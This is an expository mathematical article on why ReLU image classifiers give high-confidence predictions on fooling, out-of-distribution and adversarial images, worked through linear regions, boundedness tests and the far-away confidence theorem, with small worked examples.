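# Fooling images, out-of-distribution images and the unbounded linear regions of neural networks

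## Background on classifiers, confidence and three kinds of misleading image

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. They output a label and a percentage, which users commonly read as the classifier's confidence. The label is usually right on images similar to the training data, but on other inputs the percentage can be very misleading. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

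Two years later, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) traced one failure of this sort to the geometry of the network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* proves that for ReLU networks, a very common family, confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction as the input grows without limit, under a mild condition on the weights. Real images cannot grow without limit, because every pixel has a darkest and a brightest value, so the theorem does not by itself explain the failures on real images. What label and what confidence does a classifier output for inputs unlike anything in its training data? Is that output forced by the way the network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear?

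### From pixels to confidence

A digital image is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, each with a whole-number value from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. The 784 values, written one after another, form a vector, which is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels needs three numbers per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 196,608 dimensions.

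The valid images, those with every pixel value between 0 and 1, fill a cube known as the pixel box. Nearly all of them look like static. Hein and colleagues point out that an image drawn uniformly at random from the box has a probability of zero, or close to zero, of being a handwritten digit. Distances within the box are also limited, which matters for the theorem. In the MNIST box, the greatest straight-line distance between two images is √784, or 28, the distance between opposite corners. The network's formula, however, can be applied to any list of 784 real numbers, including lists with a pixel at −3 or 5,000, which no screen could display.

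In its simplest form, the network passes the vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, giving Wx + b. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces each resulting number t with max(0, t), so negative numbers become zero and positive ones stay unchanged. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the correct class has the highest logit for most training images.

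A function called softmax turns the K logits f_1, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(f_k) gives an equivalent form:

p_k = 1 / [1 + the sum of exp(f_l − f_k) over all other classes l]

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding 100 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Multiplying every logit by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, keeps the classes in the same order but widens the gaps, and confidence rises to 99.995%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that because the exponential grows so fast, even small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially.

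Softmax also sets a minimum confidence, which is 10% for ten classes and occurs when all ten logits are equal. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", so the probabilities it gives to its known classes always add up to 100%, whatever the input. This design assumes that the images a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training images. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

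### Linear regions

Each ReLU acts as a switch. For a given input it is either on, and passes its number through, or off, and outputs zero. Take all the inputs that produce one particular on/off pattern across the whole network. On that set every ReLU amounts to multiplying by 1 or by 0, so the layers become a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, and the chain collapses into a single affine function Vx + a, with one fixed matrix V and one fixed vector a. (An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the literature often says "linear" for both.)

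Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their network has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. When y is greater than x and both are positive, the first layer outputs x, y and 0, and the second outputs y − x, y and 0. The last layer subtracts the second of these numbers from the first, giving −x. When x is greater than y, y − x is negative, so the first unit of the second layer outputs 0 and the network outputs −y. The two formulas agree where x equals y, so the output changes slope there without jumping. The same is true at every such border in every ReLU network, which is why mathematicians describe these networks as continuous and piecewise linear.

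A linear region is a maximal convex piece of the input space on which the network is one affine function. A piece is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A network with N units has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so it has finitely many linear regions, though often very many.

Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, no two of them equivalent. Their small example network has seven on/off patterns, four convex pieces and three different affine functions. There are more convex pieces than functions because one function holds on an area with an inward corner, which takes two convex pieces to cover. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that the set of inputs sharing one pattern is always convex, but caution that a connected area with a single affine function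 need not be. The far-away theorem should be read as referring to convex regions, since its proof relies on convexity.

Practical image classifiers add other operations to plain layers and ReLUs, but many of these keep the network piecewise linear. Convolution, which slides one small set of weights across the image, is a special case of matrix multiplication. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Average pooling replaces a patch of numbers with their mean, which is linear. Max pooling keeps the largest number in the patch. This creates new borders at the inputs where a different entry becomes the largest, but the operation is linear between them. Hein and colleagues include all of these in their theorem, together with leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

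Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, fall outside it. *PEANO-ViT* (2024) names softmax, GELU and layer normalisation as their core non-linear functions, and none of the three is piecewise linear:

- Softmax attention mixes information from different patches, using weights that it computes from the patches themselves with exponentials.
- Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the numbers by ten therefore leaves the result unchanged.
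- GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, so it bends gradually where ReLU has a corner.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem for ReLU networks does not automatically extend to GELU networks, even though a single GELU unit flattens to zero on one side and approaches a straight line on the other. The shape of a single unit suggests that a GELU network would drift away from its target on one side only, but the network they measured drifted on both. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise also used GELU, so that result is not an instance of the theorem.

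### Fooling images, out-of-distribution images and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are recognisable images changed slightly so that the classifier errs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made them in a single step by shifting every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increased the classifier's error. With shifts of 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (piecewise linear, like a ReLU network) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people can still read such digits easily.

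Their explanation also relies on linearity. If each of n pixels changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, a linear unit's output shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. This happens close to the data and would happen even if every linear region were bounded, so the mechanism differs from the one in the theorem about inputs far from the data.

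A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. Someone has to search for such an image, and the search does not start from a real picture. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the term, and its examples include white static that a network labels a lion. Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, regard fooling as one symptom of a broader tendency of neural networks to learn good borders between classes without confining each class to the neighbourhood of its examples. The decision region of "lion", meaning the set of all inputs that receive that label, then includes many inputs that are not lions.

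An out-of-distribution image is any image from a source other than the training distribution, whether or not someone designed it to mislead. One example is a printed letter given to a classifier of handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 92% on one collection of printed characters. Random noise is also out-of-distribution, as is a sharp photograph of an animal that is not one of the classifier's classes.

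| | Recognisable to people? | Designed to mislead? | How far from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Yes | Yes | Close, by construction |
| Fooling image | No | Yes | Usually far, with no set limit |
| Out-of-distribution image | Often | Not necessarily | Anywhere from near to far |

The last column depends on the distance measure. Salehi and colleagues observe that two images can be close in pixel values but far apart in the features a network computes from them. In the theorem, "far" means a distance that grows without bound, but even the farthest image in the table stays inside the pixel box.

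Some images fit more than one of the three kinds. Hein and colleagues made what they call adversarial noise by starting with a noise image and changing each pixel by at most 0.3 to maximise the classifier's confidence. The average confidence of an ordinarily trained digit classifier rose from 46.3% on the original noise to 100.0% on the adjusted noise. The result is a fooling image because it is unrecognisable and made deliberately, but the method is the one used to make adversarial examples, and the starting point is an out-of-distribution image. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a similar case that starts with a recognisable photograph from outside the training classes. A classifier with low confidence on the original photograph may have very high confidence after a marginal change to it.

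### Calibration and detection

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images it labels with 80% confidence, it should label 80% correctly. We can check this on test images from the training distribution because each has a true label among the classes. If the classes are the ten digits, a photograph of a chimpanzee has no true label among them, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong and any confidence above the minimum of 10% is unjustified. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) therefore compares probabilities with long-run frequencies only for in-distribution data.

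For unfamiliar images, researchers usually ask whether confidence can at least separate them from familiar ones. The detector accepts an image if confidence is above a threshold and flags it otherwise. Researchers commonly measure its success in two ways.

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%.
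- The false positive rate at 95% true positives fixes the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then reports the share of unfamiliar images that pass as well. Lower is better.

Both measures depend only on how the images rank by confidence, so a classifier can do well on them even when its confidence is far too high. The digit classifier with 91% average confidence on noise still had an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually even more confident on real digits. From such results, Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are useful for comparing images, although they are misleading when read alone.

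The same classifier can also look much better on one measure than on the other. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 85.0%, but the confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. On adversarial noise, their digit classifier had an AUROC of 3.1%, far worse than guessing, because it almost always gave the noise higher confidence than the digits.

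## Bounded and unbounded linear regions

A linear region is unbounded if it contains a ray, so that an input can move forever in one direction without leaving the region. Every ReLU network has unbounded regions, because finitely many regions cover the whole input space, which bounded regions alone could not do. The weights determine whether a particular input lies in an unbounded region, and the calculation is short for a small network.

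### A region as a list of inequalities

Run an input x through the network and record which hidden units are on. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b is on at some other input z when w·z + b is positive. The unit is therefore in the same state at z as at x if z satisfies one linear inequality (inputs exactly on a border count as belonging to both sides):

- If the unit is on at x, the inequality is −w·z ≤ b.
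- If the unit is off at x, the inequality is w·z ≤ −b.

Deeper units receive the outputs of earlier layers instead of z itself, but for a fixed on/off pattern those outputs are affine functions of z. Let A_k and b_k be the weight matrix and bias vector of layer k, and let D_k be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on at x and a 0 for each unit that is off. Before the ReLU, the units of layer k hold the numbers P_k z + q_k, where

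P_1 = A_1 and q_1 = b_1

P_(k+1) = A_(k+1) D_k P_k and q_(k+1) = A_(k+1) D_k q_k + b_(k+1)

Let S_k be a second diagonal matrix, with +1 for units that are on and −1 for units that are off. The pattern at z matches the pattern at x if S_k (P_k z + q_k) ≥ 0 in every layer. If we stack the rows of −S_k P_k into a matrix W and the entries of S_k q_k into a vector v, the region of x is the set of all z with Wz ≤ v. W has one row for each hidden unit.

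*Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) uses this construction, which comes from earlier work by Shepeleva and colleagues. Zhang and Wu developed it independently in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and point out that each row is, up to sign, the gradient of one hidden unit with respect to the input. The inequalities describe the inputs that share x's on/off pattern. These inputs may form only part of a linear region, but in the example below they form all of it.

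A direction of unboundedness is a nonzero vector u with Wu ≤ 0, meaning that no entry of Wu is positive. If x satisfies Wx ≤ v, then W(x + tu) = Wx + tWu ≤ v for every t ≥ 0, so the ray from x in the direction u stays in the region. Conversely, every unbounded region has at least one such direction. Whether a nonempty region is unbounded therefore depends on W but not on v.

### An example with seven regions

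Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden units and two classes, A and B:

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

A = 2h1 + h3, B = 2h2 + h3

The units switch between on and off at the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. Three units allow eight on/off patterns, but all three cannot be off at once, because two inputs that are zero or negative cannot add up to 1 or more. That leaves seven regions, each with its own pair of formulas for the logits.

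| Units on | Where | Logit A | Logit B | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 1 + x1 − x2 | 1 − x1 + x2 | Yes |
| h1, h2 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2x1 | 2x2 | No |
| h1, h3 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 1 + x1 − x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | No |
| h2, h3 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 − x1 + x2 | No |
| h1 | x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2x1 | 0 | No |
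| h2 | x1 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 0 | 2x2 | No |
| h3 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | No |

The last three rows of the table list only two inequalities each because these imply the third. For instance, if x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1, then x1 ≥ 1, so the condition x1 ≥ 0 already holds. Ponomarchuk and colleagues note that in large networks, too, a region typically has fewer borders than the network has units.

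For the triangle, where all three units are on, W has the rows (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and v is (0, 0, 1). A direction of unboundedness u must be nonzero and satisfy u1 ≥ 0, u2 ≥ 0 and u1 + u2 ≤ 0, but only u = 0 satisfies all three inequalities. In the region across the triangle's sloping edge, h3 is off and the third row becomes (−1, −1). Every nonzero u without negative entries is then a direction of unboundedness, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

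### Testing whether a region is bounded

In two dimensions we can find a direction of unboundedness by looking at a drawing. With 784 inputs we need a procedure, and Ponomarchuk and colleagues give one. A non-empty region Wz ≤ v is bounded exactly when two conditions hold:

- W has a trivial null space, meaning that Wu = 0 only for u = 0.
- Some vector y, with every entry at least 1, solves Wᵀy = 0.

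Each row of W points outwards across one border of the region. The vector y gives every row a positive weight, and the equation requires the weighted rows to sum to zero. This is possible only if the borders enclose the region on all sides.

The two conditions together rule out a ray. Suppose both hold and u is a direction of unboundedness. The sum of the entries of Wu, weighted by the entries of y, is yᵀWu = (Wᵀy)·u = 0. But no entry of Wu is positive, and by the first condition at least one is negative. Since the weights are positive, the sum must be negative, which is a contradiction.

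The other half of the proof uses a lemma that Erich Stiemke published in 1915. It states that for any matrix W, either some vector r satisfies Wr ≥ 0 with Wr ≠ 0, or some vector y with only positive entries solves Wᵀy = 0, but not both. If no such y exists, then such an r does, and −r is a direction of unboundedness. The test can require entries of at least 1 instead of merely positive ones because we can always multiply a positive solution by a large enough number.

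Ponomarchuk and colleagues state the lemma correctly in an appendix, but their proof of the test uses the stricter condition that every entry of Wr is positive. Some unbounded regions fail that condition, such as the half-strip 0 ≤ z1 ≤ 1, z2 ≥ 0, whose rows are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The first two entries of Wr are then −r1 and r1, which can't both be positive. The error doesn't affect the result, because the rest of the argument requires only Wr ≥ 0 and a nonzero r.

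The triangle passes the test with y = (1, 1, 1), because (−1, 0) + (0, −1) + (1, 1) = (0, 0). For the region beyond the sloping edge, Wᵀy is (−y1 − y3, −y2 − y3). If every entry of y is at least 1, both components are at most −2, so no such y makes Wᵀy zero. The null space is trivial in both cases, so only the second condition distinguishes the bounded region from the unbounded one.

Searching for y is a linear programming problem, for which fast standard solvers exist. For a network with n inputs and N units, Ponomarchuk and colleagues give a worst-case complexity of order n·N·min(n, N) for the null space plus √n·L for the linear program, where L is the number of bits needed to write out the inequalities. The second term probably understates the work, because it looks like the usual limit on a solver's number of iterations and leaves out the work within each one. The total still grows only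 polynomially. However, Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting all of a network's linear regions is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. We can therefore test the region containing any given image, but we cannot list all the regions of a realistic classifier.

Ponomarchuk and colleagues timed the program on fully connected networks with random weights. In the first series, they kept 1,074 units and varied the number of inputs, and in the second, they kept 1,024 inputs and varied the number of units. In the first series, the running time dropped once inputs outnumbered units, because the null space is then never trivial and the program can skip the second condition. For the same reason, the time jumped in the second series when the number of units reached 1,024. Because the networks were untrained, the timings don't indicate how common unbounded regions are in practice.

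They also ran the test on a network built by nesting the function max(−3x + 1, 0, 3x − 2) inside itself, which produces more linear pieces with each nesting. The program could return wrong answers when W contained identical rows, so they recommend deleting repeats first. The fault presumably lies in the numerical solution, because repeats would be harmless in exact arithmetic, where the copies of a row can share its weight. The basic interior-point solver in SciPy, a widely used Python library, also failed for numerical reasons, but another solver, HiGHS, succeeded.

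All of this concerns the full input space, where a pixel can take any value. Zhang and Wu add the limits on pixel values to the list of inequalities. Their digit classifier has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, which give 3,072 inequalities, and the lower and upper limits on 784 pixels add another 1,568. With those limits, every region is bounded. This follows from the test, because each pixel contributes two opposite rows, and suitable weights on that pair can cancel whatever the hidden units' rows add up to in that pixel. An unbounded region that contains a valid image therefore extends to infinity only through inputs with pixel values outside the limits, which are not images.

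### Networks with fewer hidden units than inputs

If a network has fewer hidden units than inputs, W has fewer rows than columns, so its null space contains a nonzero vector u. Since Wu = 0 satisfies Wu ≤ 0, every region is unbounded. Each region extends infinitely along both u and −u, so it contains complete lines as well as rays.

The total number of units matters less than the size of the first layer. Every row of W for a deeper layer is a combination of first-layer rows, so the null space of W is the same in all regions and equals the null space of A_1. Every region is therefore unbounded if the first layer has fewer units than there are inputs, however many units follow. Gaines and Bi (2026) use this fact in a proof in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. They split an input into a part that affects the first layer's output and a part that the first layer's weights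 multiply to zero. Changing the second part leaves the first layer's output unchanged, and so the output of every later layer.

A classifier with 784 input pixels and 100 units in its first layer thus has a null space of at least 684 dimensions. Adding any vector from this null space to an image of a digit leaves the label and the confidence unchanged, however far this moves the input from the training images. The theorem on far-away confidence holds for "almost every" direction, and these directions are among the exceptions.

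A network with as many hidden units as inputs has no bounded region either, although its null space may be trivial. If the rows of W are independent, only y = 0 solves Wᵀy = 0. Enclosing a region in n dimensions takes at least n + 1 borders, just as a closed shape with straight sides in the plane needs at least three. MNIST digits have 784 inputs, so a bounded region needs at least 785 hidden units.

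A network with one hidden layer of N units and n inputs has exactly C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) regions if the units' borders are in general position (no accidental parallels or shared crossings). Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of N. Of these regions, C(N − 1, n) are bounded. The example network has seven regions, one of them bounded. With 784 inputs and 1,024 units, fewer than one region in 10^68 is bounded. This fraction counts regions, not volume or images, but it shows how common unbounded regions are in spaces of many dimensions.

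Lying in an unbounded region is therefore not a problem in itself. Correctly classified training images may normally lie in such a region, and the output may stay constant along some of its rays.

### Regions in trained networks

Deeper networks have a larger share of bounded regions, at least when they have few inputs. Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three artificial clusters of points and then listed every region. Their program starts in one region, uses linear programming to discard redundant inequalities, crosses each border, and repeats this from every new region it reaches. The table gives the average percentage of bounded regions in networks with 16 units per layer.

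| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| 3 | 65% | 82% | 89% |
| 4 | 54% | 78% | 85% |
| 5 | 44% | 71% | 82% |

The share of bounded regions rises with depth and falls with each added input. The networks with five inputs and three layers already had about 1.8 million regions. Some results for narrower networks should be set aside. For example, Gaines and Bi list 31% of regions as bounded for five inputs and two layers of four units. But with only four units in the first layer, every region contains a complete line, so none can be bounded, as their proof implies.

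They also prove that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever its width and depth. In the example network the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, and the limit is 4. Its three regions with only two borders are all unbounded. Gaines and Bi likewise found that in larger networks, regions with the smallest possible number of neighbours are always unbounded.

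Gaines and Bi also examined where training data fall. For classifiers of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, they drew 10,000 training examples at random and found that regions containing data were unbounded more often than regions overall. For a network predicting house prices in California, regions containing data were unbounded less often than regions overall. They suggest that a classifier may have to concentrate its borders between the classes, leaving many examples in the outer regions, whereas a network that predicts a quantity has to bend around the data.

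This is direct evidence that training examples can lie in unbounded regions, but it does not transfer directly to pixel space. Listing regions in pixel space would have been impossible, so Gaines and Bi studied only the last layers of each classifier, whose inputs were 5 features for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. Those features are the outputs of an earlier layer's ReLU, so they are never negative. Some regions of the feature space may therefore be unbounded only in directions where a feature becomes negative, which no image can produce. The CIFAR-10 search also stopped after 8 million regions, and that network classified only 64% of test photographs correctly.

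### Linear regions and decision regions

The borders between decision regions, where the label changes, usually differ from those between linear regions. In the example network, A − B = 2(h1 − h2), so the label is A wherever x1 is positive and greater than x2. This wedge includes all of two linear regions and half of two others, one of which is the triangle. The diagonal x1 = x2 divides each of those two into an A part and a B part. Where x1 and x2 are both zero or negative, the logits are equal, so the input gets neither label.

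Both decision regions of this network are unbounded, but a different output layer on the same three hidden units can make one of them bounded. For example, the outputs could be A = 1.5 and B = h1 + h2 + h3. The sum of the three units is 1 throughout the triangle and increases without limit in every direction away from it, so the network assigns label A only inside a hexagon around the triangle. This bounded decision region contains part of each of the seven linear regions, six of which are unbounded.

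Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove that if no layer is wider than the input, every separate part of every decision region is unbounded, so two hidden units could not have produced the hexagon. The theorem holds at any depth, for ReLU and for any continuous, strictly monotonic activation function. The output layer counts as well, so there can be no more classes than inputs. Otherwise, even a classifier with no hidden layer could confine one class to a triangle in the plane by surrounding it with three others.

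Beise and colleagues start their proof at the last hidden layer. The network predicts a class wherever that class's logit exceeds all the others, which gives one linear inequality per rival class. These are too few to enclose a point, so the set where they hold is unbounded and contains a path to infinity. Because the layers are narrow, each weight matrix can be treated as square and, after an arbitrarily small adjustment, invertible. If all units are on throughout one part of the decision region, the network is an invertible affine map there, and its inverse carries the path back to the input space. If some unit is off at some point, making its input more negative doesn't affect later layers. The label therefore stays the same along a half-line, which can also be carried back to the input space through the earlier layers. In both cases, that part of the decision region reaches the edge of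 any box drawn around it.

Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements and the Topological Expressiveness of ReLU*, give another proof for ReLU networks with a single output and a threshold, and credit Johnson, and separately Hanin and Sellke, with independent proofs. They also show that in a network with n inputs and a single hidden layer of n + 1 units, a decision region has at most one bounded part, except for special choices of weights and thresholds. The hexagon, with two inputs and three units, is a bounded part of this kind.

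To test the limit, Beise and colleagues trained ReLU networks to separate points on a sphere from points on a larger sphere around it, which requires a closed decision region for the inner class. The networks had 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs and one, two or ten layers, with the layers either as wide as the input or one unit wider. The researchers trained each of the 24 combinations 100 times. Only networks wider than the input ever classified every test point correctly. Some of the wider networks with 8 and 20 inputs never did, which suggests that training may fail to find a solution even when the width allows one.

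The limit had no visible effect on images. Networks much narrower than the 784 pixels learned to classify every training image correctly in MNIST, in a similar collection of clothing pictures and in a collection of handwritten letters. This is consistent with the theorem, because an unbounded decision region can wind between the training images of other classes. A digit's decision region also reaches the edge of the pixel box easily, since a digit with a completely black background pixel already lies on the edge. Beise and colleagues leave open whether the limit would matter if it were based on the number of dimensions along which real images vary, which is smaller than the number of pixels.

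In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) prove a related theorem, that every decision region is connected (in one piece) if the first hidden layer is no wider than the input, no later hidden layer is wider than the one before, and the weight matrices of the hidden layers have full rank. The activation function must be continuous, strictly increasing and able to output any real number. Leaky ReLU qualifies, but ordinary ReLU does not, because it is flat below zero. Beise and colleagues construct a ReLU network with two inputs and hidden layers of two units in which one decision region has two separate parts. Connected regions are a strong restriction on a classifier, since images of one class need not form a single continuous family. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend at least one layer wider than the input.

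Concern about open decision regions predates ReLU networks. In *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, Gori and Scarselli (1998) proved that networks of sigmoidal units (smooth units whose output levels off on both sides) can only separate classes with open surfaces if they have no more hidden units than inputs, so they cannot enclose a cluster of examples. With more hidden units, the surfaces can be closed, but this is not guaranteed. Even a very wide classifier cannot close the decision regions of all its classes, because every point of an unbounded input space, apart from exact ties, receives some label, and so at least one class must extend to infinity.

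## Why confidence approaches certainty far from the data

In any classifier, the region assigned to at least one class extends to infinity, but confidence could still be low there. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) calls 1/K, the minimum confidence for K classes, the desirable limit because there are no training data that far away. The confidence of ReLU networks almost always approaches 1 instead.

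Hein and colleagues published the theorem at a computer vision conference in 2019. It concerns a ReLU network whose logits on linear region l are V_l z + a_l, so that row k of the matrix V_l holds the slopes of class k's logit. Suppose that no V_l contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class k with

p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

In other words, for any ε > 0, some scale α gives confidence of at least 1 − ε. The points αx form a ray that starts at the origin (the black image, if black pixels have the value 0) and passes through x. "Almost every" means that any exceptions have zero total volume.

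### The proof

As α grows, the ray αx eventually enters an unbounded linear region and stays there. A linear region is convex, so the ray cannot leave it and come back, because the segment between the two visits would have to lie inside the region. Each region therefore contains the ray for at most one unbroken interval of α. There are finitely many regions, so finitely many intervals cover all values of α from 0 upwards, and at least one of them has no upper end. Hein and colleagues instead argue by contradiction that a ray that changed regions forever would eventually have to re-enter one. If the ray runs along a border, it belongs to the regions on both sides under the convention in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), which treats a unit at exactly zero as both on and off. The formulas for those regions agree on the border.

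In the final region, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k

where v_k is row k of that region's matrix. As a function of α, this is a straight line with slope v_k·x and intercept a_k. If one class has a steeper line than all the others, its lead over each of them eventually grows without limit. The intercepts can delay this but can't prevent it.

As the lead of the winning class k grows without bound, every exponent f_l − f_k in the second form of the softmax formula tends to minus infinity, so the sum tends to 0 and the probability of class k tends to 1.

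The condition on the rows rules out ties between classes for almost every input. Classes l and m have equal slopes along the ray only if (v_l − v_m)·x = 0. When the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the input space and therefore no volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so the union of these hyperplanes also has no volume. When the rows are identical, every x satisfies the equation and the argument fails.

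The proof does not use the training data, so the theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones. The phrase "far from the data" applies only because any training set occupies a limited part of the input space.

### Confidence along a ray

The network with seven regions has logits A = 2h1 + h3 and B = 2h2 + h3, where h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2) and h3 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At x = (0.6, 0.2), inside the triangle, the logits are 1.4 and 0.6. The ray αx leaves the triangle at α = 1.25, where h3 reaches zero, and stays in the next region for all larger α, with logits 1.2α and 0.4α. Since h3 contributes equally to both logits, the gap between them is 0.8α along the whole ray, and the confidence is 1 / [1 + exp(−0.8α)].

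| Scale α | x = (0.6, 0.2) | x = (0.4, 0.3) | x = (−0.6, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| 8.63 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 50% |
| 34.53 | Above 99.9999% | 99.9% | 50% |

On the middle ray, confidence reaches 99.9% at four times the distance because the gap is only 0.2α. On the last ray, confidence stays at the minimum.

Confidence can fall before it rises, and the far-away label may differ from the label at x. The other output layer from the previous section, A = 1.5 and B = h1 + h2 + h3, confines class A to a hexagon. At (0.6, 0.2), the network with this layer predicts A with 62.2% confidence. As α grows, the confidence falls to 50% at α = 1.875, where the ray leaves the hexagon. The label then changes to B, and the confidence in B reaches 99.9% at α = 10.51.

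### The network without its biases

We can find the far-away label without following the ray. ReLU has the property that max(0, αt) = α·max(0, t) for any positive α. In the first layer, W(αx) + b equals α(Wx + b/α), and the factor α passes unchanged through the ReLU. The same step works in every later layer. The logits at αx are therefore α times the logits at x of a network with the same weights and every bias divided by α. As α grows, those biases shrink to zero, and since the output depends continuously on the biases,

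f(αx)/α → f_0(x)

where f_0 is the same network with all biases set to zero. The logits of f_0 at x are exactly the slopes v_k·x from the proof.

In the example, removing the biases turns h3 into ReLU(−x1 − x2), which is 0 at (0.6, 0.2). The logits of f_0 are then 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, and their difference, 0.8, is the rate at which the gap grows in A's favor. In the hexagon network, the constant 1.5 is a bias. Without it, A has a logit of 0 and B has a logit of 0.8, so the label far from the data is B.

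The margin m of f_0, meaning its highest logit minus its second highest, also determines how far the ray must go. Let c be the largest amount by which any other class's intercept exceeds the winner's. Once the ray has reached its final region, confidence is at least 1 − ε for every

α ≥ [ln((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) + c] / m

With two classes and ε = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.91. This gives 8.63 for the first ray in the table (c = 0, m = 0.8) and 10.51 for the hexagon network (c = 1.5, m = 0.8). With ten classes, the logarithm rises only to 9.10. Temperature scaling divides all logits, and therefore the margin, by a constant, so confidence still approaches certainty, but farther along the ray.

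The same argument applies to a ray that starts at any point x0, so f(x0 + αu)/α tends to f_0(u) as α grows. Unless f_0 has a tie for its largest output at u, all rays in direction u end with the same label, whether they start at a training image or at random noise.

### Regions where two classes rise together

Confidence does not approach certainty in every unbounded region. The last column of the table comes from the unbounded region where x1 and x2 are both negative, and a quarter of all directions from the origin lead into it. Only h3 is active there, and both logits equal 1 − x1 − x2, so V has two identical rows, (−1, −1). The logits grow without limit but stay equal, so confidence remains at 50% at any distance.

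Confidence approaches certainty only if one logit increases faster than all the others. Short explanations of the theorem can obscure this condition. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) attributes the effect to an "outer linear region" in which the network keeps increasing or decreasing.

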